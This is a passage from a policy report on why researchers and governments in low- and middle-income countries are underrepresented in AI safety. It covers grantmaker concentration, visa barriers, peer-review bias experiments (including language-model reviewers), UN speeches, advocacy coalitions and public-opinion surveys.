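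So either the other 34 countries barely applied or their proposals did worse than average. UK AISI could settle which by publishing its applications by country. Worse results wouldn't prove unfairness, because the proposals may have been weaker on relevance, feasibility and the capability of the team, which reviewers scored. Testing whether the scoring was fair would take something like a blind review.

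### Whether a few dozen evaluators decide

Some governance practitioners outside the usual centres argue that safety funding depends on a very small group of people who went to the same institutions, know one another and look for the same signs of talent. In their view, this can exclude people elsewhere even if nobody is prejudiced, because busy evaluators fund people whose quality they can check through friends, and nobody they know can vouch for someone in Lagos.

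By one rough estimate from March 2026, only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Manifund's staff figures total about 140, but these include operations and communications staff. Coefficient has the most, with 43 people on AI-focused grant teams. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and could plausibly move more than $100 million.

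Good evidence also shows that the funders overlap. Moskovitz provides most of Coefficient's money, and he supplied nearly half of the latest main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences. The thirteen funders therefore represent considerably fewer than thirteen independent opinions. When the Coefficient post's author named four colleagues hired straight from university or soon after to show that newcomers were welcome, a commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

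A footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* credits much of Coefficient's recent success in starting new organisations to people from outside its staff's immediate networks. This is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, but the post gives no numbers, and someone outside a San Francisco funder's immediate network could easily live in another wealthy city, such as London.

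Early support from a few people can lead to much larger sums. In August 2023 four people with budgets from Manifund, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, gave a total of $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. According to *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Manifund chose this success story to help raise money, and someone else might have funded Timaeus anyway. But a group doesn't get this kind of early funding if nobody with such a budget has heard of it.

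More money may help less than expected. Coefficient describes three ways of finding grants: assessing proposals, renewing past grants, and working out what is missing and then recruiting a founder to build it. It has shifted towards recruiting founders, which takes the most staff time per dollar, and closed an open call to make room for this work. In a comment under the post, the writer Scott Alexander objected that good organisations could use the money right away, and named five as examples, all American or British. Alexander was making a quick point about unspent money, not drawing up a list of the most deserving organisations, but his examples fit the suggested mechanism, in which funders who are short of time support the organisations that come to mind.

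This pressure is likely to grow. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation will give away $37–100 billion a year across all causes once both companies are public. Even a small part of that would overwhelm the current evaluators. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced one response, a public database of projects and a $1 million trial round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The round drew 581 applications and funded 33, so open calls do attract applicants.

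The evidence therefore supports the premises that there are few evaluators, that they overlap, and that most money doesn't go through open applications. The argument's conclusion, that equally good applicants from LMICs lose out as a result, is plausible but untested.

### Visas and the cost of travel

Citizens of nearly every low- and middle-income country need a visa to enter the United States, and most need one for Europe too. Countries in Europe's Schengen area refused about 15% of short-stay visa applications in 2024, but nearly half of those from Nigeria. These rates cover tourists and relatives as well as researchers, who may be refused less often because they have an invitation and a job to return to. The rates also exclude people who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

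Canada refused visas to a number of African AI researchers who were due to attend the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS in Montreal in 2018, and did the same when the conference was held in Vancouver in 2019.

American entry rules have since become stricter. In June 2025 a presidential proclamation barred nationals of twelve countries, with some exceptions, and restricted visas for seven more. Another, in force from 1 January 2026, lengthened the list and suspended new visitor and student visas for Nigerians, among others. Of the eight African countries that produce most of the continent's AI papers, only Nigeria was on the list then. In August 2025 the United States also began requiring refundable bonds of $5,000 to $15,000 from some visitors, starting with citizens of Malawi and Zambia. Even the smallest bond is more than a year's average income in any low- or lower-middle-income country.

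If flights, a hotel, registration and a visa cost $3,000, the trip costs an American about 3.5% of a year's average income, and someone in a lower-middle-income country at least 65%. BlueDot's average rapid grant is also about $3,000, and BlueDot now explicitly offers these grants for travel. This solves the problem of paying for the trip, but not of getting a visa.

Jobs and funding in AI safety, as well as conferences, increasingly require people to be in San Francisco. All 15 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November 2026 were there. BlueDot has moved its headquarters to the city and is building a campus for more than 200 people. It also runs an "Incubator Week" there, which pays participants' expenses and offers up to $200,000 to those whose pitch it backs. Applications for the November 2026 session closed on the 11th, five days before it began. That was enough time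 to book a flight from London, but someone in Dhaka without a US visa would have had almost no chance of attending.

The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises remote jobs, but asks staff to spend two to four weeks a year with the team in the San Francisco Bay Area. A person who can't get a visa may therefore be ineligible even if they could do the daily work.

### Barriers that have fallen

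When the pandemic forced NeurIPS online in 2020, attending no longer required a visa or a plane fare. Yet in the count by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, lower-middle-income countries' share of papers was only slightly higher that year than in 2015 or 2025. This suggests that visas and fares don't explain much of the gap in papers. They may explain more about who meets future employers, co-authors and funders, which publication counts don't measure.

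Access to models has recently become much cheaper. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need little computing power, and a researcher with a laptop can now query systems that nobody had in 2019. Cheaper access could help explain the surge in India's safety articles between 2019 and 2024, but much of that surge probably came before capable open-weight language models were common, and India's AI research was expanding anyway. At the top conferences, where large experiments count for more, lower-middle-income countries' share hasn't risen in the same way.

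The newest change is the growth in small grants. BlueDot had made 27 grants before 2026, worth about $12,000 in total, and by 1 November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million. It promises quick decisions, in five days on average for a rapid grant. Its career grants generally start at $20,000, which is more than four years' average income in any lower-middle-income country. A few hundred of these grants in LMICs would make a large difference, because the field has so few people there. A hundred grants of $20,000 would cost $2 million, about 0.1% of what safety funders expect to give away in 2026.

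## Experiments on bias against authors by country and language

Experiments that show judges the same work under different names or addresses can test whether equally good work does worse because of where it comes from. Counts of authors, members and grants are not enough to show this. The experiments closest to AI safety come from medicine, ecology and computing.

### The same abstract from Freiburg and Addis Ababa

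In *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research* (2017), Harris and colleagues asked English clinicians, who thought they were taking a speed-reading survey, to rate four research abstracts presented as coming from Harvard, Freiburg, Addis Ababa or Mzuzu in Malawi. A month later, the clinicians rated the same abstracts with the rich-country and poor-country addresses swapped. Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, reports that 347 of the 551 first-round respondents completed both rounds and that only three noticed the change.

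The effects were small. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020), a review that Harris co-wrote, reports them on a scale from 0 to 100. A rich-country address added 4.5 points for relevance and 3.05 for willingness to recommend the abstract to a colleague. It also added 1.35 points for strength of evidence, but that difference could be due to chance. Smith puts the first two effects at around 25%, but that would require average scores below 20.

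A lower score for relevance isn't necessarily prejudice, since a doctor in Leeds may reasonably expect a study from Malawi to describe clinics unlike their own. The trial is stronger evidence that an author's address affects which research people pass on to others than that it affects how they judge quality.

A larger experiment, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), found almost no effect of either country or institution. In it, 4,147 scientists in six fields each rated one abstract for originality, credibility, significance and clarity. The abstract appeared to come from a leading American university, a less prestigious American university, or a less prestigious university in a country with lower scientific status. On a scale from 4 to 20, the average effect of either country or institution was probably no more than 0.28 points.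 That limit equals about 1.75 points on a 100-point scale, which is above the 1.35-point effect on strength of evidence among the English clinicians, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

Only about 7% of the scientists Nielsen and colleagues contacted took part, and people prone to this bias may have been less likely to answer. All the universities in the study were active enough in research to appear in an international ranking, so it left out many universities in poor countries.

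The strongest evidence of a country effect comes from real submissions to the journal Functional Ecology, which from 2019 to 2022 randomly decided whether reviewers would see authors' names. Editors sent 1,432 of the 3,739 submissions for review. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports that authors in richer countries got higher scores and more invitations to revise when reviewers knew who they were, while authors in poorer countries did about equally well either way. This looks like a bonus for rich countries rather than a penalty for poor ones, but when journal space is limited, favoring some authors has much the same effect as penalizing the others.

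About 60% of reviewers in the anonymous group knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right, so the trial probably understates the effect of names. It also can't separate the effect of a country's reputation from that of its universities, because reviewers who saw an author's name also saw their country and university.

### Fame and institution at a computing conference

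Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, separated these influences better. They randomly split the programme committee of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, into two groups of 121 reviewers. Each of 500 papers went to two people who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not, though 47 papers ended up with only three reviews. (Skopec and colleagues give almost 2,000 reviewers, which is about the number of reviews.)

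Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the scores it got from reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names. They estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a positive score from reviewers who could see the names. The last column converts these odds into the chance of a positive score for a paper of average quality. For such a paper with none of the features they examined, the chance would be about 14%.

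| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | Chance of a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author at a top company | 2.10 | 1.31–3.35 | 25% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 1.05–2.53 | 21% |
| Author at a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09–2.29 | 20% |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 | 0.71–1.86 | 16% |
| From the United States | 1.01 | 0.66–1.55 | 14% |

The effects of author fame and institution are clear. Neither country effect is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect, and comparing the United States with all other countries groups wealthy countries such as Germany with poorer ones such as Ghana. A preference for prestigious institutions can also disadvantage authors from poorer countries, even if reviewers have no bias about nationality, because those countries, except China, probably have few of the top 50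 computer science departments.

In an earlier trial at the American Economic Review, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, foreign authors did better when reviewers could see who they were, so the effect does not always run in the same direction.

WSDM switched to anonymous submissions in 2018, according to *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019), and so did ICLR, one of the three main machine learning conferences. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 ICLR submissions from before and after the change and found that scores for the most prestigious authors fell. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the result fits the WSDM experiment. NeurIPS and ICML also hide names, so open favouritism by reviewers is a weak explanation for the low share of papers from poorer countries at all three main conferences. However, reviewers can still recognise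 work they have seen online.

### Who does the judging

Reviewers also seem to favour authors from their own country. In *Geographical Representation of Author Country Among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy examined 204,718 submissions to 60 science journals, comparing reviewers of the same manuscript to rule out differences in quality between papers. Reviewers from the author's country were 4.78 percentage points less likely than the manuscript's other reviewers to recommend rejection. This could be favouritism, or these reviewers may have understood the work better.

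Authors in high-income countries got a same-country reviewer 4.97% of the time, compared with 2.66% for authors in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Multiplying that difference by the 4.78 points gives an average advantage of only about 0.1 percentage points per review. American authors, 30% of whose reviewers were American, have an advantage of about 1.3 points over authors in the poorer group. Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy report in an earlier version, *The effect of reviewer geographical diversity on evaluations* (2025), that hiding authors' names reduces the effect.

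Programme committees, which review papers for computing conferences, can be compared with the authors they accept:

gap = (region's share of committee seats) − (region's share of accepted papers)

Garcia Lopez, López Alet and colleagues (2026), in *How international are international computing conferences?*, calculated this for 13 computer systems conferences from 2020 to 2024. Asian institutions had a shortfall of more than ten percentage points at at least nine conferences. The shortfall was 10.9 points at NSDI, 14.0 at SIGCOMM and 38.0 at ATC, where North American institutions had a surplus of 31.9. At Middleware it was only 2.2 points.

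A gap like this doesn't prove that organisers passed over qualified people, because committees usually draw on researchers with a track record. Asia's share of ATC papers rose from about 5% in 2012 to 63% in 2024, so even a fair committee would probably lag behind the change in authorship. Comparing committees with the papers of five years earlier would help to distinguish this delay from exclusion.

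The effect on decisions may also be modest. Even if every missing Asian reviewer at ATC had come from the author's own country, the 4.78-point preference would change the chance of a favourable review by less than two points. But this calculation leaves out committee members' influence on which problems a field considers important. The study provides little evidence about the poorest countries, because "Asia" combines China with Japan and Singapore, and the comparison leaves out Africa and South America.

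*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* found that an author's region and institutional prestige were both strongly correlated with whether editors at *Science* sent a paper for review. Differences in paper quality could explain these correlations.

### The cost of working in a second language

Many of the difficulties of working in English arise before submission. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023), Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency reported needing about 91% more time than native speakers to read a paper in English. Non-native speakers also reported having papers rejected because of their English about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did.

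These are researchers' own accounts, and some may blame their English for rejections that had other causes. The extra reading time is harder to dismiss. If a native speaker spends ten hours a week reading papers, a colleague who takes 91% longer needs about nine more hours for the same reading. Language models can now translate papers and polish drafts, which should reduce these disadvantages, though they help less in live discussion.

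Reviewers can still judge an author's English when names are hidden. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lepp and Smith (2025) found ICLR reviewers especially critical of writing by authors in countries where English is less widely spoken. Without an experiment, we can't tell whether this reflects prejudice or less clear writing.

Barkhordar and colleagues studied a different problem, in which reviewers mark a paper down for the language it studies. They used a language model to check 15,645 reviews of natural language processing papers. It detected bias in 0.37% of reviews of English-only papers and 14.79% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English. The most common complaint was that a method might not work in other languages, even when the authors had never claimed it would. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean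 to include tests on Japanese.

Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a reviewer who never asks for other languages in an English-only paper leaves no biased comment to detect. The study also doesn't show how many papers are rejected because of such comments. Still, the double standard would matter for someone testing whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali, and researchers who speak those languages are more likely to be interested in that work.

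### Reviews written by language models

Language models now write many conference reviews. ICLR banned AI-generated reviews, but a detection tool classified over 21% of its 75,000 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

Visible affiliations affect the scores that language models give papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 ICLR papers, each labelled in turn with eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. Most comparisons were ties, but among papers that ICLR had accepted, GPT-4o Mini scored the version labelled with the higher-ranked university higher 15.3% of the time and lower 6.2%. One Gemini review said that a University of Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

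This experiment mainly tests the effect of prestige. The highly ranked group included Peking and Tsinghua universities, and the lower-ranked group included two American universities and a German one. But five of the eight lower-ranked universities were in low- or middle-income countries, compared with two of the eight highly ranked ones, so the experiment can't fully separate prestige from country. The models are also old now. *Prestige over merit* (2025), another audit, also found that identical papers had a higher risk of rejection when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions.

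Newer models' reviews seem to depend more on how confident a paper sounds than on whether its English seems native. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 ICLR papers in different styles and had six other models review them. Whether the style was native or non-native made a small difference that varied by model, while confident wording consistently helped. But the non-native versions contained no grammatical errors, so the experiment is weak evidence about how models review papers in poor English. The cautious versions also had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, which probably exaggerated the benefit of sounding confident.

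Models may also favour people from poorer countries. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, asked five models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, mainly when their countries were poor. Two small models favoured the North. In a pilot without the limit, all five approved every request, so the preferences appeared only when the models had to turn someone down. Sharing an article isn't the same as judging its quality, but a funder using a model to rank applicants shouldn't assume that the model is neutral or that its bias favours applicants from rich countries.

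### What carries over to AI safety

The experiments suggest that bias at a single review stage explains little of the global gap. If all authors in low- and lower-middle-income countries faced a disadvantage as large as the top-university effect at WSDM, removing it would raise their share of papers at the main machine learning conferences from about 1% to at most 1.6%. These countries have about 45% of the world's people. About eight stages in a row, each with the same bias, would produce a gap this large (1.58⁸ ≈ 39). A career includes many selection stages, including university admission, doctoral places, jobs and grants, so small biases could add up.

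The results from anonymous review apply best to safety papers at these conferences. Much other safety work appears on forums such as LessWrong, where readers usually see a name or pseudonym. A pseudonym can hide a writer's country, but it doesn't reduce the effort of writing a long argument in a second language.

Hiring and grant panels normally know who the applicants are, so they are more like the WSDM reviewers who could see authors' names than those who couldn't. Prestige may influence them even more, because they judge people as well as finished work and often have little time. But a track record is evidence of whether someone can carry out a project, so hiding it could make decisions worse. A fair test would keep the applicant's experience the same and change only their country or how famous their university is.

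No published experiment seems to have done this for AI safety jobs, grants or forum posts. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 14% to 20%, about the size of the top-university effect at WSDM, would take roughly 600 independent decisions on each version of the application. The Alignment Project received just over 800 applications in total. Several funders would probably have to pool their evaluators, or ask each evaluator to score many applications with the countries swapped at random.

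## Reasons given by governments and researchers outside wealthy countries

Ministers, campaigners and researchers outside wealthy countries have offered their own explanations for why some people never submit papers and some governments never send delegates, which experiments on reviewers can't explain. These accounts should be read with some caution, because ministers are usually bargaining, advocacy groups are campaigning, and researchers who write about neglect often need funding.

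### Six governments at the United Nations

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Governments disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he also said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). He argued that a safety agenda could become a way to shut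 countries out of the technology if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back.

Whether slowing AI would have this effect depends on the method. If the leading developers stopped training larger models for a year, the countries behind them would catch up a little. If governments instead restricted exports of chips or access to finished models, countries without either would fall further behind. Dar's objection is therefore much stronger against export restrictions than against a pause by the leading developers. Pakistan also has a diplomatic interest in making the objection, since it helped found WAICO, China's new AI organisation, which Dar praised in the same speech. But the complaint is older than WAICO. Pakistan's defence minister warned against a "technological monopoly" in September 2025, according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under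 UN charter*.

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, sounded much less worried, telling the Assembly that the country refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". In the full text, Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly* (2026), he compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He does not complain about exclusion in the two paragraphs on AI, although elsewhere in the speech he demands two permanent African seats on the Security Council.

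A year earlier, though, Nigeria had told the Assembly that AI must stand for "Africa Included", according to the United Nations. Nigeria also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A single speech is weak evidence of a government's views and even weaker evidence of its future actions.

The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, or simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. The country's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to Congo's cobalt, which gives the country something to bargain with.

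President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. Argentina is the clearest case of a government that would do little about AI safety even if it were represented in every forum.

Barbados, which the World Bank classes as high-income, asked for rules that every state has had a chance to shape. Its request suggests that a country can be left out for being small as well as for being poor. In November it co-hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants called for human control of frontier models and shared computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because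 a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Only Argentina and Nigeria gave reasons for worrying less about AI's risks. The other four asked for more rules or a bigger part in making them. Official attitudes are a poor guide to where researchers work. Dunya News reports that President Trump has called concerns about AI risks a "hoax", yet American authors contribute to more safety articles than authors from any other country. So Shettima's remark about paranoia is unlikely to explain why Lagos has few safety researchers.

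### What advocacy groups asked for

Advocacy groups were more hostile to the AI industry than most of these governments were. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance addressed a joint statement to the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026. The Forum describes itself as 45 organisations from the Global South. The Alliance has 26 organisations in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

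In the summary of their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance blame a "neocolonial" pattern of development in which communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI but have no power over it and see few of the gains. They want governments to end this extraction, hold companies to account, share the value of data more fairly and invest in public computing power. They also want to apply a principle from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones have more.

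None of these demands is specifically about losing control of advanced AI or about its use in weapons. The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) likewise concentrates on rights, the environment, labour protections and corporate accountability. The Alliance also asked for agreed "red lines" for uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy and well-being, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*. These groups therefore want firm limits on AI, but their starting point is concern about rights and economic power rather than about what the most capable models might do.

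The coalitions say that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. That figure looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners and all Chinese companies together hold about 76%. Capacity is still extremely concentrated, so the lower figure barely weakens the coalitions' argument.

The coalitions don't speak for their governments. They want companies to face more liability, whereas Milei offered companies less. They criticise both Chinese and American technology companies, while 13 African governments have joined WAICO. A foreign ministry and an activist in the same city will give different reasons why "the Global South" keeps its distance from AI safety.

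### Present harm and distant catastrophe

Researchers most often complain about the definition of safety. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduces a set of Brookings Institution articles on AI safety in the Global Majority. It argues that institutions in wealthy countries decide what safety means and pay too much attention to "speculative existential risks" and too little to the harm AI already does. Their tests also assume Western knowledge. Developers have promoted their models' scores on the American bar exam, for example, when they could also have used West Africa's school-leaving exam or Thailand's medical licensing exam.

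In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out workers who have no formal records, or a welfare system may cut off payments without any way to appeal. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms.

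Orembo's strongest point is that many safety measures depend on other institutions. A company's transparency report, for example, does much less where regulators, courts and journalists can't act on it. The same model with the same paperwork can therefore be safer in Denmark than in a country with no working data protection authority. Orembo also cites the UN scientific panel's example of machine translation that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", a mistake that a test for bioweapons knowledge would not detect.

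The full argument depends on four claims: institutions in rich countries set the safety agenda, they give most of their attention to catastrophic risks, people in poorer countries have more reason to care about other harms, and this mismatch is what keeps those people away. The membership of the safety institutes supports the first claim. The second fits those institutes and the Bletchley summit, but it fits research less well, because safety papers at the leading AI conferences overtook ethics papers only after 2020. Before that, someone in Nairobi could join a bigger field by studying discrimination by AI than by studying loss of control.

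The last claim is the weakest, because researchers in poorer countries are about as scarce in bias and fairness work as in safety work. Broadening the definition to include work like Orembo's seems worthwhile in itself, but it would not add many researchers from these countries to the count.

### The reply that severe risks reach everyone

Orembo calls concerns about frontier models legitimate, and other African researchers go further. Darlington Akogo, of the health company minoHealth AI, prompted an AI system called Moremi Bio to design toxic substances with no safeguards in place. Akogo concluded that people with little technical training might misuse such tools, and told a webinar in September 2025, "I don't think we are taking this seriously enough". Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes the webinar. Akogo chose to work on one of the risks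 that critics associate with Western laboratories. The experiment doesn't show that an attack is likely, because designing a poison on a computer is much easier than making one.

At the same event, Samuel Segun presented the African safety agenda he co-wrote. It defines safety to include existential risks as well as ethical, economic and environmental ones, and lists loss of control alongside election manipulation and job losses. The agenda would add subjects to AI safety without removing any.

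Cecil Abungu leads the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety. In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) see good reason to worry that highly capable AI could cause a global catastrophe, but they object to the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe can do much about it. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore, and coalitions of countries in the Global South, could also make a substantial difference, partly because of how companies build and use advanced models and partly because such coalitions have shaped international rules before.

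Poorer countries may also be less able to cope when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The larger population of high-income countries can't account for a gap of more than 80 to 1.

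This reply shows that poor countries have a lot at stake, but not that they should spend scarce money on reducing the risk. A government could believe every warning about advanced AI and still leave the research to others. Nigeria, for example, has nearly 3% of the world's people, so if it paid for research that made a global disaster less likely, Nigerians would bear the whole cost and get about 3% of the benefit. If it spent the same money testing medical translation in its own languages, nearly all the benefit would stay in Nigeria.

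But that reasoning applies even more strongly to the United Kingdom, which has 0.9% of the world's people and runs one of the leading safety institutes. It can afford both kinds of work and has more influence over the companies that build frontier AI. The disagreement is therefore more about influence than exposure. If Southern countries can change what happens, as Abungu and colleagues argue, frontier safety is a reasonable use of some of their researchers' time. Otherwise, the deployment risks Orembo describes should come first, almost regardless of how dangerous frontier AI is.

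The two sides overlap more than the argument implies. Okolo and Abungu co-wrote an article in Brookings' *AI Safety and the Global Majority* on building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa.

### Two accounts from Nigeria

Anthonio Oladimeji organises AI safety work from Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria. People who hear about this work usually pause politely, as if wondering whether it counts as AI safety. In *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, Oladimeji (2026) describes a field whose main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley, whose conferences are held in San Francisco and London, and which offers Africans almost no money or community. Oladimeji writes that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands".

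Taken literally, that number is too low. Commenters pointed to ILINA, the Global Center on AI Governance, a hub at the University of Cape Town and CASA, a new centre led by Sumaya Nur Adan. A partial list already has ten people: Abungu and Grace Chege at ILINA; Adan at CASA; Segun and Rachel Adams at the Global Center; Orembo and Scott Timcke at Research ICT Africa; Akogo; Oladimeji; and Hadiya Usman, whose essay is discussed below. ASH Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* lists six people on its leadership team. Even if one or two people are on both lists, the total is well above ten, not counting the groups' other staff and fellows.

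Oladimeji's figure could still be about right for people who work full-time on risks from advanced AI. According to the essay, most of the Africans in the field do safety work alongside other jobs, and several of those named above work mainly on policy or health. Either way, the number is small for a continent with 1.4 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. A proportional share of the roughly 1,100 full-time safety staff estimated for 2025 would have been nearly 200.

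In replying to the comments, Oladimeji partly revised the diagnosis, saying that the African groups were more active than they looked from outside and that the problem was that the wider safety community couldn't see them. This fits the worry that funders find grantees through people they know. Oladimeji also reports that Nigerians on the safety courses tend to ask why nobody had told them about the subject before. They had chosen to take a course, so they were probably more interested than most, but their question is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for other topics.

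While translating a safety leaflet for schools in northern Nigeria into Hausa, which has over 60 million native speakers, Usman (2026) found no word for "deepfake" and had to write a whole sentence instead. Hausa also had no equivalent for "prompt" in the sense of an instruction to an AI system. In *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, Usman argues that people who can't discuss a risk in their own language also miss out on protection from it.

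Missing vocabulary is probably more a symptom of exclusion than a cause. English speakers had no word for deepfakes until recently either, and languages regularly borrow technical terms once enough people need them. Usman's argument about emergencies is stronger. If someone used AI to help cause an outbreak in northern Nigeria, health workers would have to reach people through Hausa-language networks. Planning for that requires Hausa speakers, whether people classify the work as addressing present harm or catastrophe.

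### What the public thinks

Ministers and researchers may not share the views of their fellow citizens. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Levels of concern did not divide by national income. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, similar to the figures for the United States, Italy, Australia and Greece, while South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%.

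A country's wealth seems to affect how much its people have heard about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. People who know little about AI are unlikely to have decided that its risks matter less than other problems.

Some evidence also suggests that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The researchers recruited respondents online, which in a country like Nigeria misses many poor and rural people, so the true gap could be smaller.

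Pollsters also survey people in poorer countries less often. Only nine of Pew's 25 countries were middle-income, and none was low-income. Pew's main question doesn't distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of losing control of AI, so it is weak evidence of how much people support work on catastrophic risks. The surveys suggest that people in poorer countries are somewhat more hopeful about AI and much less informed about it. They give less support to the idea that people there have heard the warnings and dismissed them.

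### How far priorities explain the gap

Governments were absent from early AI governance bodies more because they were excluded than because they chose to stay out. Most were not invited, and several have since asked for a role in making the rules. Some of the absence may also be voluntary. Orembo says countries outside the safety institute network deny themselves a chance to shape the agenda, though the network's members decide who joins.

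Different priorities probably explain only a small part of the gap among researchers. Researchers from outside wealthy countries are scarce across machine learning, and Africans who do want to work on frontier risks describe a lack of money, jobs and contacts. Apparent preferences may also depend on what funders will pay for. For example, a graduate in Kampala who would happily study deceptive AI systems, but can only find a salary for work on crop disease, will appear in the data to prefer agriculture.

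The available accounts probably exaggerate exclusion, because people who feel shut out of AI safety have more reason to write about it than people who considered the field and chose malaria research instead. The most useful new evidence would come from a survey of AI researchers in poorer countries who don't work on safety. It could ask whether they had considered safety work, what put them off, and whether they would take a paid job in it. If most would turn down the job, differing priorities would deserve much more weight as an explanation than this report gives them.

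## Whether wider participation changes AI safety results

Supporters of wider participation in AI safety make three arguments: people affected by AI deserve a say in it, international rules need broad consent to work, and outsiders notice failures that insiders miss. Only the third implies that wider participation would change the results of safety research, and researchers can check it by testing AI models.

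### A say, consent and expertise

Adan makes all three arguments in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. Adan, who now leads the African centre CASA, wrote it for GovAI, a British research organisation, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit.

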